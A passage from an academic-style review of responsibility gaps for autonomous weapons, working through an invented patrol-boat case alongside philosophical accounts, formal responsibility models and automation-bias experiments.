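The operator has the best excuse, since his recall command could no longer reach the boat. The legal reviewer, who limited the boat to waters "substantially free of civilian traffic", also has a fair excuse. But nobody specified how many civilian boats that phrase allowed or made anyone responsible for checking.

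The designer reported the problem, which is more than many would have done, but also built a boat that could fire without a link on a class of vessel it was bad at recognising. If the navy asked for daylight trials against modern hulls, the tester did the job, though a careful tester would have recorded that the pass covered nothing else. The procurement official could have asked what the pass covered. Leaving out the annex had the same effect whatever the reason, but the supplier is the hardest to excuse if someone there did it to help the sale, and much less at fault if an editor cut it to save pages.

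The commander took a risk that he could foresee even without the annex.

Several of the people behind the patrol boat cannot say, as each of the passers-by could, that acting alone would have made no difference. If the designer or the commander had chosen a different lost-link rule, the fishermen would have been saved, and a trial against wooden hulls at dusk would probably have kept the boat out of service. Their better excuse is that they did not know what the others knew, but it is weak for anyone who could easily have asked, as the procurement official could.

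It is therefore doubtful that the case meets van de Poel's definition. At least the commander, and perhaps the supplier, may deserve blame for the two deaths. But each was careless about something smaller, such as a summary or a rule for jamming. The families may feel that none of these faults is as serious as what happened.

### How the two problems compound

The control problem arose after the jamming began, when nobody could reach the boat. The many hands problem goes back to the months before, when people could have retrained the software, told the boat to hold fire whenever it had no link, or kept it in harbour. Control over the boat was divided among them, and so was the knowledge they needed to use it well.

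On a crewed boat, a gunner would have brought the pieces together. She would have seen a man hauling in a net without needing the annex, and if she had fired anyway, investigators would have started with her. Without a gunner, they have to look to earlier decisions, where the work is most divided. Most replies to the control problem also place responsibility there. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* applies this argument to recruitment software that discriminates against applicants. No person made the discriminatory decision, but the developers or the company using the software may be indirectly responsible for it. The institute warns that the argument does not always work, because of the many hands problem.

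Everyone involved can then blame both the machine and the other people. The commander can say that the boat chose the target and that nobody had told him about wooden hulls. The designer can say that the software classified the target and that others chose the waters. Blaming the machine is a poor excuse for someone who knew its weakness, and blaming colleagues is a poor excuse for someone who could have prevented the harm alone. The two excuses are harder to answer together, because an investigator who rejects the first by pointing to a human decision finds that several people shared it.

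The control problem and the many hands problem also make each other worse. If the designer had recorded nothing, investigators might be unable to tell whether the training images, the camera or the evening light caused the error, so they might not know whose work to examine. Because the commander had never heard about the wooden hulls, he could not set sensible limits in advance, his main form of control.

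### The chain of command

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armed forces already have a solution. A military hierarchy distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limits what each may decide. Soldiers make their own choices within their orders, and their superiors answer for those orders. If an autonomous weapon operates within the same system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. Sparrow had argued that neither the programmers nor the commander could fairly be blamed for the weapon's actions.

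This deals well with decisions that pass down through the ranks. A navy should be able to name who closed the zone and who authorised the boat to fire without a link. Wood (2024) similarly argues that, for military technology in general, one or more humans are almost always obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows.

The patrol boat case shows a limit to both arguments. The important information had to pass from a company to a ship's commander through a summary, a test report and a purchase, and much of that route lies outside the chain of command. It is easier to tell from a hierarchy who gave an order than who should have told that person about a technical annex. Thompson also saw a danger that, with hierarchical answers, people may blame the commander for his position and stop asking what he could have known. The legal doctrine of command responsibility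 raises a similar question about what commanders should have known.

### Acting jointly

Miller starts from how people act together. He describes a soldier who reports a man digging in the ground, apparently to bury a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, and members of its crew study the pictures and correctly judge that he is a terrorist laying a bomb. The commander then gives the order, and the operator fires.

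He then reduces the case to an Analyst, who makes the judgement, and an Operator, who fires. The Operator would not fire unless the Analyst identified the bomb, and the Analyst would not report it unless the Operator was going to act on the report. They also share the end that the man should die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb, and neither would have this end without the other. Miller calls this a joint action. Each person is individually responsible for their own contribution and also, jointly with the other, individually responsible for the killing.

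On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. If the Analyst and the Operator are both fully responsible, they remain so when a third person is also responsible. This is a good answer to anyone at the supplier or the navy who says "I was only one of many".

The account fits the patrol boat less clearly. The tester and the commander had never met, and the supplier may have wanted only to fulfil a contract. They may have shared the aim of giving the navy a working boat, but nobody aimed to kill fishermen, and nobody made a judgement about the fishermen's vessel for others to act on. Miller can reply that people are also jointly responsible for omissions, including failing to prevent or report others' wrongdoing. This extends responsibility to more of the people involved, but only to those who knew enough to see that there was something to prevent.

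The fit is worse if robots replace the Analyst and the Operator. Miller argues that the robot that fires still depends on the one that identifies the target, but not the reverse. Each carries out the task people programmed into it, and neither has an end because the other does, so the killing is no longer their joint action. The humans' joint action is the earlier decision to deploy the system.

Miller also makes the more practical proposal that armed forces redesign their roles to close some responsibility gaps in advance. Institutions can attach duties to a role, and whoever takes the role acquires moral responsibilities that nobody had before. The invented navy might appoint an officer to read every technical annex, brief each commander on the weapon's known errors, and refuse release until both have signed. Delivering a warning like the one that failed to arrive would then be that officer's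 duty.

Holding the officer responsible would be fair only if the officer had access to the supplier's documents and the power to stop a deployment. Otherwise, the navy would only have chosen in advance whom to blame. Even an officer with both could not report a weakness that nobody had discovered.

Miller suggests that when many small contributions produce a harm, courts might hold a whole unit criminally liable, even if no single contribution would normally count as a crime. He would include only the members who were jointly at fault and vary the punishment with each one's part, so commanders could be punished more severely than their subordinates. This might have given the courts a way to hold the ferry company liable. But a court would have to establish who was at fault before it could decide who belonged to the unit, and fault is hard to establish in the patrol boat case.

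### Sharing out the consequences

In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Smith (2022) argues that institutions should first assign responsibility by fair rules, much as they assign taxes and benefits, and that individuals then have the responsibilities those rules give them. He takes this model from the political philosopher John Rawls and offers three reasons for applying it to autonomous weapons.

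One reason Smith gives for looking to institutions is that individuals cannot carry the burden of responsibility. He imagines a drone clearing a room ahead of soldiers. It combines radar and laser measurements, instantly classifies a person inside as a combatant, and kills them. Even if the software could explain itself, the commander could not have followed the calculation in time to stop it. Another reason is that institutions shape what soldiers can see and do. Soldiers come to rely on drones much as people rely on smartphones to store phone numbers they once memorised, so those who choose the equipment and write the doctrine partly determine how soldiers act. His last reason is that some things that matter belong to institutions, such as the trustworthiness of their testing and the assurance civilians have that soldiers will not abuse their power.

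Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people to account. A company might have to compensate the victims and a commander might lose a promotion, while others face prosecution or public disgrace. He uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to decide who should face what, imagining that people choose the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a lieutenant with a drone would reject rules that protected executives and left lieutenants to take the blame, but anyone who might have to answer for the lieutenant's choices would also object to excusing lieutenants entirely. He expects the resulting rules to extend accountability beyond the chain of command to politicians, contractors and defence officials.

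He gives an example from his own work teaching ethics to naval officers. Defence consultants had shown him simulations that indirectly influence what the military buys and how it fights. The simulations contained no civilians, so nobody using them could learn which tools would avoid killing civilians.

For the patrol boat, these rules might make the supplier pay, end the commander's prospects of promotion and require the head of procurement to explain the missing annex in public. That seems better than looking for one culprit, though it may not resolve the responsibility gap, as Smith claims it does. A rule that denies an officer promotion after any wrongful attack may be fair to officers in general and still fall on one who did nothing wrong. He would be accountable without being to blame, and Sparrow's question about who was morally responsible for the deaths would remain open. There is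 also the practical obstacle that the ministries and contractors who write the real rules know which positions they occupy.

### What designers answer for

Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, agree that designers can be responsible for what their weapons do, but disagree about what follows from this. Both use Forge's distinction between an artefact's primary, derivative and secondary purposes. The primary purpose is what the designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when soldiers use the threat of the rifle to stop an incident. A secondary purpose is one the artefact happens to serve, such as holding a flower in the rifle's barrel.

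Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose of what they design. A lorry's primary purpose is to carry goods, so its designer is not responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. A weapon's designer provides a means of killing, which Forge thinks is wrong unless there is good reason to believe that the weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He argues that no designer can have such a reason, because designs remain usable after the wars they were made for. The Soviet Union used the T-34 tank against Nazi Germany and later to help crush the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. Forge concludes that nobody should do weapons research.

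Galliott finds this too demanding. He argues that if conscientious engineers leave, less reputable firms will do the work. He thinks that people with the skill to make weapons safer have a duty to use it, for example by building a weapon that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike. He also objects that Forge treats responsibility as all or nothing, although teams design all modern weapons and their members should bear different degrees of it. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees but responsibility does not.

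If responsibility comes in degrees, a large enough project might leave each engineer with very little. If only blame comes in degrees, every engineer who knowingly worked on the patrol boat's targeting software is responsible for providing a means to kill, however large the team was, and the open question is how much blame each deserves. But this is responsibility for making the weapon. For a particular killing, Forge requires that the designer had reason to believe the weapon would be used in that conflict, and he admits that his account adds nothing to the existing debate about machines that target the wrong people. He also believes that the wrong had already occurred when the weapon came into existence. That would be just as true of a boat that never fired on anyone, so it cannot explain what was particularly wrong about the deaths of the two fishermen.

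On Galliott's view, the patrol boat's designer is responsible for more than leaving out a warning about wooden hulls. A designer who can write that warning can often also write a rule that stops the boat from firing when it detects a wooden hull.

### What happens when the responsible person is known

All these replies assume that somebody will act on the answer. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts it. He is responding to a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon should accept moral responsibility in advance for effects that nobody can predict. They call this a "moral gambit" and limit it to non-lethal weapons. It would greatly reduce the many hands problem, since specific people would be on record as having accepted responsibility. But Chomanski thinks that in the US military, probably nothing would happen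 to those people if the weapon caused unforeseen harm.

His main example is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

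Chomanski attributes this to incentives, drawing on a 2014 Amnesty International report. Investigations depend heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and soldiers have little reason to report one another. Commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when a trial might call their own judgement into question. He adds that voters and politicians know little about foreign policy, while reporters depend on officials for access. If commanders expect no consequences, they may use autonomous weapons too readily.

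The Kabul strike does not prove that incentives were the cause. If many people each made a modest mistake, the commanders may have been right that no individual deserved punishment, and the case would then resemble the ferry. An outsider cannot easily tell the two explanations apart, partly because the people who judged the case belonged to the organisation that made the mistake. The strike does show that such an outcome can occur without autonomy, since people chose the target. This supports the position of *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), which attributes any accountability gap created by AI to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to anything inherent in the technology.

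Chomanski also warns that effective accountability can make people too cautious. People blame the US Food and Drug Administration if it approves a harmful drug, but seldom for the deaths that occur while a good drug awaits approval. In the early 1980s, its reviewers were ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because the quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who must accept personal responsibility for an autonomous weapon might likewise leave it in harbour when it could have saved lives.

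Both dangers can exist in the same armed force, because it can be lenient about some errors and timid about others. For the patrol boat, though, the drawbacks of caution are fairly small. An officer who feared blame might have forbidden the boat to fire without a link, which would have left the harbour less well guarded during jamming. Whether that rule would save more lives than it lost depends on how often real attackers and fishermen approach.

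### Whether the responsibility gap is only a many hands problem

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to two older problems, many hands and collective agency. If an AI system could be morally responsible, it would form a responsible collective with the people around it, and philosophers already have theories about such collectives. If it is an agent that cannot bear responsibility, or not an agent at all, the remaining problem is how to divide responsibility among humans. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) instead treat the gap as a set of separate problems.

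A lone inventor who releases an armed robot poses a difficulty for the reduction. Suppose her robot keeps learning and later kills someone in a way she could not have foreseen. Anyone who finds a responsibility gap here must attribute it to the loss of control, since responsibility is not divided among several people. A defender of the reduction can say that there is no gap, because either she is to blame for releasing the robot or the death was an accident. But that answer assumes that earlier decisions settle all questions of blame, which Matthias and Sparrow deny.

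The two problems also differ in who is left to hold responsible. In a many hands case, as van de Poel defines it, the group can still be held responsible. In the cases that worried Matthias, pooling everyone's knowledge would not have helped, because the machine learned its behaviour after it left them.

This suggests sorting real cases by whether one person, given all the knowledge and authority that were spread across the organisation before launch, could reasonably have been expected to prevent the harm. For the patrol boat, the answer is yes, because someone who knew about both the wooden hulls and the fishermen would not have let the boat fire without a link. If no reasonable trial could have revealed the weakness, the answer might be no. In that case, reorganising the navy would not have saved the fishermen, and only a boat that held its fire, or someone able to stop it, could have.

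## Formal models of divided control and responsibility

Whether one person could have prevented a harm depends partly on how everyone's contributions combined. Computer scientists, engineers and philosophers have tried to express this relationship in formulas. Their models leave out much of what matters for blame, such as intentions, but researchers can use them to test common beliefs, for example that each person is less responsible the more people are involved.

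### How many other things would have had to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a familiar test: an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives odd results when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so it seems that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead ask how much else would have had to change before one person's act decided the outcome. They define that person's degree of responsibility as

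1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. After an 11–0 victory, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 victory, every vote for the winner was already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. Anyone whose act did not cause the outcome scores 0.

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong boat after three people have each made a mistake. If a tester, a legal reviewer and a commander each carried out a check, and any one of them could have stopped the attack by doing their check properly, then k is 0 for each person and each scores 1. If instead the mistakes were a faulty sensor, an outdated map and a mistyped patrol zone, any one of which would have caused the attack by itself, then correcting the map would have changed nothing unless someone had also corrected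 the sensor and the zone. In that case k is 2 and each person scores 1/3.

In each case, three people made mistakes, so the difference comes from how the mistakes combined. If a hundred people each miss a check that would have stopped the attack, all hundred score 1. The patrol boat's designer and commander would also each score 1, since either could have changed the lost-link rule.

Three people can each score 1, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The name matters because other people's mistakes can lower a person's score. The sensor's maker would score 1 if the sensor had been the only fault, but scores 1/3 because two other people were also careless. American tort law generally rejects this reasoning. One wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury,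 and the victim may be able to recover full damages from either. The law seems right, at least about blame, because the sensor was just as badly made in both cases.

The score also depends on how the modeller describes the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. Suzy then scores 1/2 if the modeller excludes the unlikely case in which Billy's accurate throw misses, and 1 otherwise. An investigator who models two boats firing at the same target would face similar choices.

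### Sharing out the total

Another weakness is that the formula counts only the fewest changes that would make a person's act decisive, not how many ways there are to make it decisive. Suppose that a recall order needs the signatures of the commander and either of two deputies, and nobody signs. Each of the three scores 1/2, because one other signature would have made theirs decisive. The scores are equal even though no recall was possible without the commander, while either deputy could have replaced the other.

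*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among people who produce it together. The three officers can sign in six possible orders, and each officer's share is the fraction of those orders in which their signature completes the recall. The commander's signature does so in four orders and each deputy's in one, so the commander gets 2/3 and the deputies get 1/6 each.

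| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks fail; any one would have stopped the attack | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Three faults occur; any two would have caused the attack | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Three faults occur; any one would have caused the attack | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Nobody signs a recall that needs the commander and one of two deputies | 1/2 each | Commander 2/3, deputies 1/6 each |

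The Shapley value handles the recall better, but it cannot distinguish between the other three cases because it always divides a total of 1 and the three people play identical parts. It compares people within one event, whereas the degree of responsibility can also compare events. An investigator needs the degree of responsibility to determine whether a person's lapse was decisive, but may find the Shapley value more useful for dividing a compensation bill.

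### Blame as an average over beliefs

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known. Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, the degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and he dies. One marksman has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live ones. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill.

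The measure can also use what a person should have believed. If a commander thinks there is a 2% chance that his order will be the decisive cause of a civilian's death, his degree of blame is 0.02. If he ignored a test report that would have led him to put the chance at 30%, his degree of blame based on what he should have believed is 0.30. The formula works with either probability but doesn't determine which one to use.

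The average also leaves out that all ten marksmen in the firing squad knew the prisoner would die and agreed to take part. On Miller's account of joint action, each could be fully responsible for the killing, and 1/10 seems far too low. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. Even so, Chockler says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the degree of responsibility captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

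### How much the operator adds to the machine

An investigator can apply these measures to an event that has already happened. An engineer who is designing a weapon wants to know in advance how much difference its operator will usually make. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, answer this with entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator makes the final decision, the human share is

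H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is what the weapon finally does, Y is the software's classification, and H is entropy. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left after the observer sees the classification. The share is 0 if the observer can always predict from the classification what the weapon will do, and 1 if the classification doesn't help at all. The general formula replaces Y with everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected.

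Take software that recommends an attack half the time and holding fire the other half. An operator follows 95% of the recommendations of each kind. The weapon still attacks half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation can predict the result with 95% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. For an operator who follows 99% of the recommendations, it falls to about 0.08. Both operators could have rejected every recommendation, but they rejected so few that they had little effect on what the weapon did.

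Douer and Meyer also model a weapon that has to distinguish targets from similar objects it should not attack. The operator has some independent information, knows how good the software is and combines the two rationally. When the software is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The operator always makes the final decision, but a rational operator defers to much better software. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor.

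Disagreement about values can restore some of the operator's influence. When the software was three times as good as the operator at recognising targets and they applied similar standards for attacking, the operator's share was under 10%. It rose to 40–50% when their standards were very different, because the operator then had a reason to overrule the software. Their standards might differ, for example, because the operator cared much more about avoiding mistaken attacks.

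Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In their model, an operator who must approve each attack can have the same share of responsibility as one who can only veto attacks, since both have the same information and choices. But the model does not account for time. If the operator hesitates for ten seconds, a weapon that fires unless vetoed will attack, but one that needs approval will not.

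#### What the score rewards

The formula attributes to the human everything that the machine's output does not predict, because the model assumes no random noise inside the system. As a result, careless behaviour can raise an operator's score. Suppose one operator rejects 5% of recommendations of each kind after noticing fishing nets or civilian radio calls, and another rejects the same proportion by pressing the wrong button at random. Both score 0.29. An operator who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. One who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts every result.

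A good operator can also score badly. An expert who studies every case and agrees with excellent software 99% of the time gets the same 0.08 as someone who approves almost everything without looking. The expert would have stopped many attacks if the software had been worse, but the score reflects only how each operator behaved with the software they had. A navy that set a minimum score would therefore encourage needless overrides. It would do better to treat a low score as a reason to test whether operators can recognise a wrong recommendation, perhaps by inserting some deliberately.

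More seriously for the many hands problem, the model divides influence between one operator and one machine, so it counts everything designers, testers and commanders decided beforehand as the machine's part. It assigns a human share of 0 to a weapon that people launch and cannot recall, even though people chose its targets, its range and the moment of launch. Douer and Meyer are right to warn that operators with little influence may face unjustified liability, but a score near zero does not show whether someone else deserves the blame.

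### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, ask whether any way of making decisions together can rule out responsibility voids, meaning outcomes for which nobody is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

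To decide who contributed, they use the legal NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The faulty sensor counts as a cause because it was enough to cause the attack by itself, even though the map and the zone were also wrong. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this test with the definition of causation behind the 1/(k + 1) formula.

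Their simplest example of a void involves two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both contributed to the missed meeting, but neither is responsible, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. Two ships approaching head-on would be in the same position if each captain had to guess which way the other would turn. The collision rules remove this void by requiring both to turn to starboard. A captain who turns to port then has a better alternative and can be to blame.

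Voids can also seem to arise when a committee votes. Suppose that three officers will release a weapon if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether it recognises its targets, whether its link is secure and whether the waters are clear. Each officer doubts a different point, so every question passes by two votes to one. The navy releases the weapon although all three officers think it should not. Pettit holds that nobody is responsible in cases of this kind. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any officer could have blocked the release by voting no on a point they did not doubt. A void arises only if such strategic voting is morally wrong.

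This answer preserves individual responsibility, but navies want honest answers to technical questions, and officers who hide their real opinion of the link in order to stop a release make the record less useful. A better remedy would be to ask the officers a fourth question, whether to release the weapon at all.

Braham and van Hees also describe voids that arise from ignorance, when everyone has good reason to think that a danger is impossible. They had argued in 2011 that such voids are unlikely in committees, but they concede that the argument is much weaker elsewhere. A weapon passes through companies, test ranges and headquarters whose staff never meet, so it falls outside the setting where their argument is strongest. But few people in that chain could honestly say they thought a mistaken attack was impossible, and anyone who thought it merely unlikely may have been able to reduce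 the risk.

Their main theorem shows that a procedure must give one person the power to force any outcome if it never leaves a void and always makes everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome responsible for the same features. An organisation that shares its decisions must therefore accept either voids or what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They prefer fragmentation. For the patrol boat, the supplier might be responsible for the missing warning and the commander for the lost-link rule.

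The theorem shows that a void or fragmentation will occur in at least one possible situation, but not how often. It also treats responsibility as something a person either has or lacks, so a tester who could have run one more trial counts as responsible in the same sense as a supplier who hid a defect. This misses the shortfall of blame in cases like the 1987 ferry sinking or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which Da Silva also mentions.

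### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove that, above a certain level of autonomy, some groups of people and AI systems cannot have any acceptable division of responsibility. They require a division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome may have a share of the responsibility.
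- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share may be larger than the probability that they could give to the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share must reach a minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops, in which people and AI systems keep responding to one another. An example would be an operator who corrects two targeting programs that adapt to the corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI system one score for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores, and Λ is the smallest product in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.

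The rest is arithmetic. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ), but Completeness requires 1. This is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For the operator and the two programs, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.2, so together they can take at most 0.6 of the responsibility, and at least 0.4 is left unassigned. The proof does not need Non-Vacuity.

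This result has less bearing on fully autonomous weapons than its title suggests. The theorem does not apply to a weapon that people launch and never contact again, however autonomous it is, because they are not in a feedback loop with it. Under the theorem, large groups are also easier to deal with than small ones, because each member can take a further share. The threshold rises to 0.9 for a loop of ten, the opposite of what one would expect from the many hands problem.

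The proof also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that people in the loop have limited information about the outcome, and infer that these people must give it a low probability. But someone who knows only that a weapon fires at 95% of the craft it meets can be 95% confident that it will fire at the next one. The theorem leaves out this base rate, although a formula in the appendix includes it.

A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound because knowingly taking a serious risk can make a person fully to blame even if the harm was unlikely. Someone who loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger has a one-in-six chance of killing him. If the stranger dies, few people would say that the shooter bears only a sixth of the responsibility.

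The Foreseeability Bound also causes trouble in cases without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian, does so, and is the only contributor. The bound limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.01, while Completeness requires it to be 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict below their threshold by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for the driver and for most rare accidents. The two axioms therefore conflict whenever a harm is unlikely enough, whether or not an autonomous system is involved.

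Completeness is also open to challenge, because some harms are partly or wholly accidents. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that an unassigned share looks the same as a failure to find the people responsible. However, their calculation gives shares to the AI systems as well as to the people. Sparrow and Miller both deny that a machine can bear responsibility, and if they are right, the operator in a loop with two programs must bear all of it. The Foreseeability Bound, as Tibebu and Shemtaga apply it, rules this out whenever Λ is above 0, even if the loop is far below their threshold.

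## Experiments on supervising machines and assigning blame

Douer and Meyer assume in their model that operators are rational and know how good their software is. Real operators may defer to the software too much or too little, and they may misjudge how much they contribute. Psychologists and political scientists test this by asking people to make a decision, letting a machine advise them, and counting how often they change their minds. Most of the participants have been students or members of the public.

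### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator who approves an attack on a fishing vessel because the software labels it an attack craft makes an error of commission. Errors of omission matter most for people on the loop, whose job is to notice trouble and step in. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

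Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's decisions without judging them. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a long queue of targets or an order to approve everything above a certain score. An officer who follows such an order may not trust the software at all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) makes a similar distinction. When soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because procedures require it, the paper attributes the resulting errors to decisions higher up in the organisation, not to the operator's own bias.

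More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one. A navy that improves its targeting software may therefore make its operators less likely to catch the remaining errors.

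### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested errors of commission in a simulated drone mission, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

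The robot's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The instructions also reminded them that errors could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their first answers had been right in 72% of laboratory rounds and 65% of online rounds, but after the robot disagreed, only 54% and 41% of their final answers were right. They still used some judgment, since they were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to change their minds if they had first seen civilians. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online, participants reversed their identification 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when the machine only displayed text.

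These reversals are not clearly irrational. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. If this means they thought they were right about 55% of the time, they should have accepted advice from anyone who was right more often. They would also have expected even a perfect adviser to disagree with them about 45% of the time, so frequent disagreement was not an obvious sign that the robot was useless. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent when nobody had told them how accurate it was and they never learned whether any answer was correct.

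Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real military targeting and that they did not test people with relevant expertise. They also had no condition in which a human gave the same random advice. The experiment therefore shows that uncertain people defer to a machine, but not whether they would defer less to a colleague.

### Advice that people could check

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn compared machine advice with human advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice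 was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn told some respondents that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

Across the whole sample, people were more likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser had been well tested. Automation bias also varied with what people knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. The survey compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it cannot show how training would affect them. It does raise the possibility that a short course on AI makes operators rely on it more than they should, and that only further training corrects this.

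In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets changed an estimated 8% of their answers to match it, compared with 18% for the comparison group, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

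The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public had also answered three years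 earlier, when AI tools were less familiar.

In the same experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, but these measures of algorithm aversion are probably far too high. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They say they included only trials where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). So the count seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change when the AI agreed.

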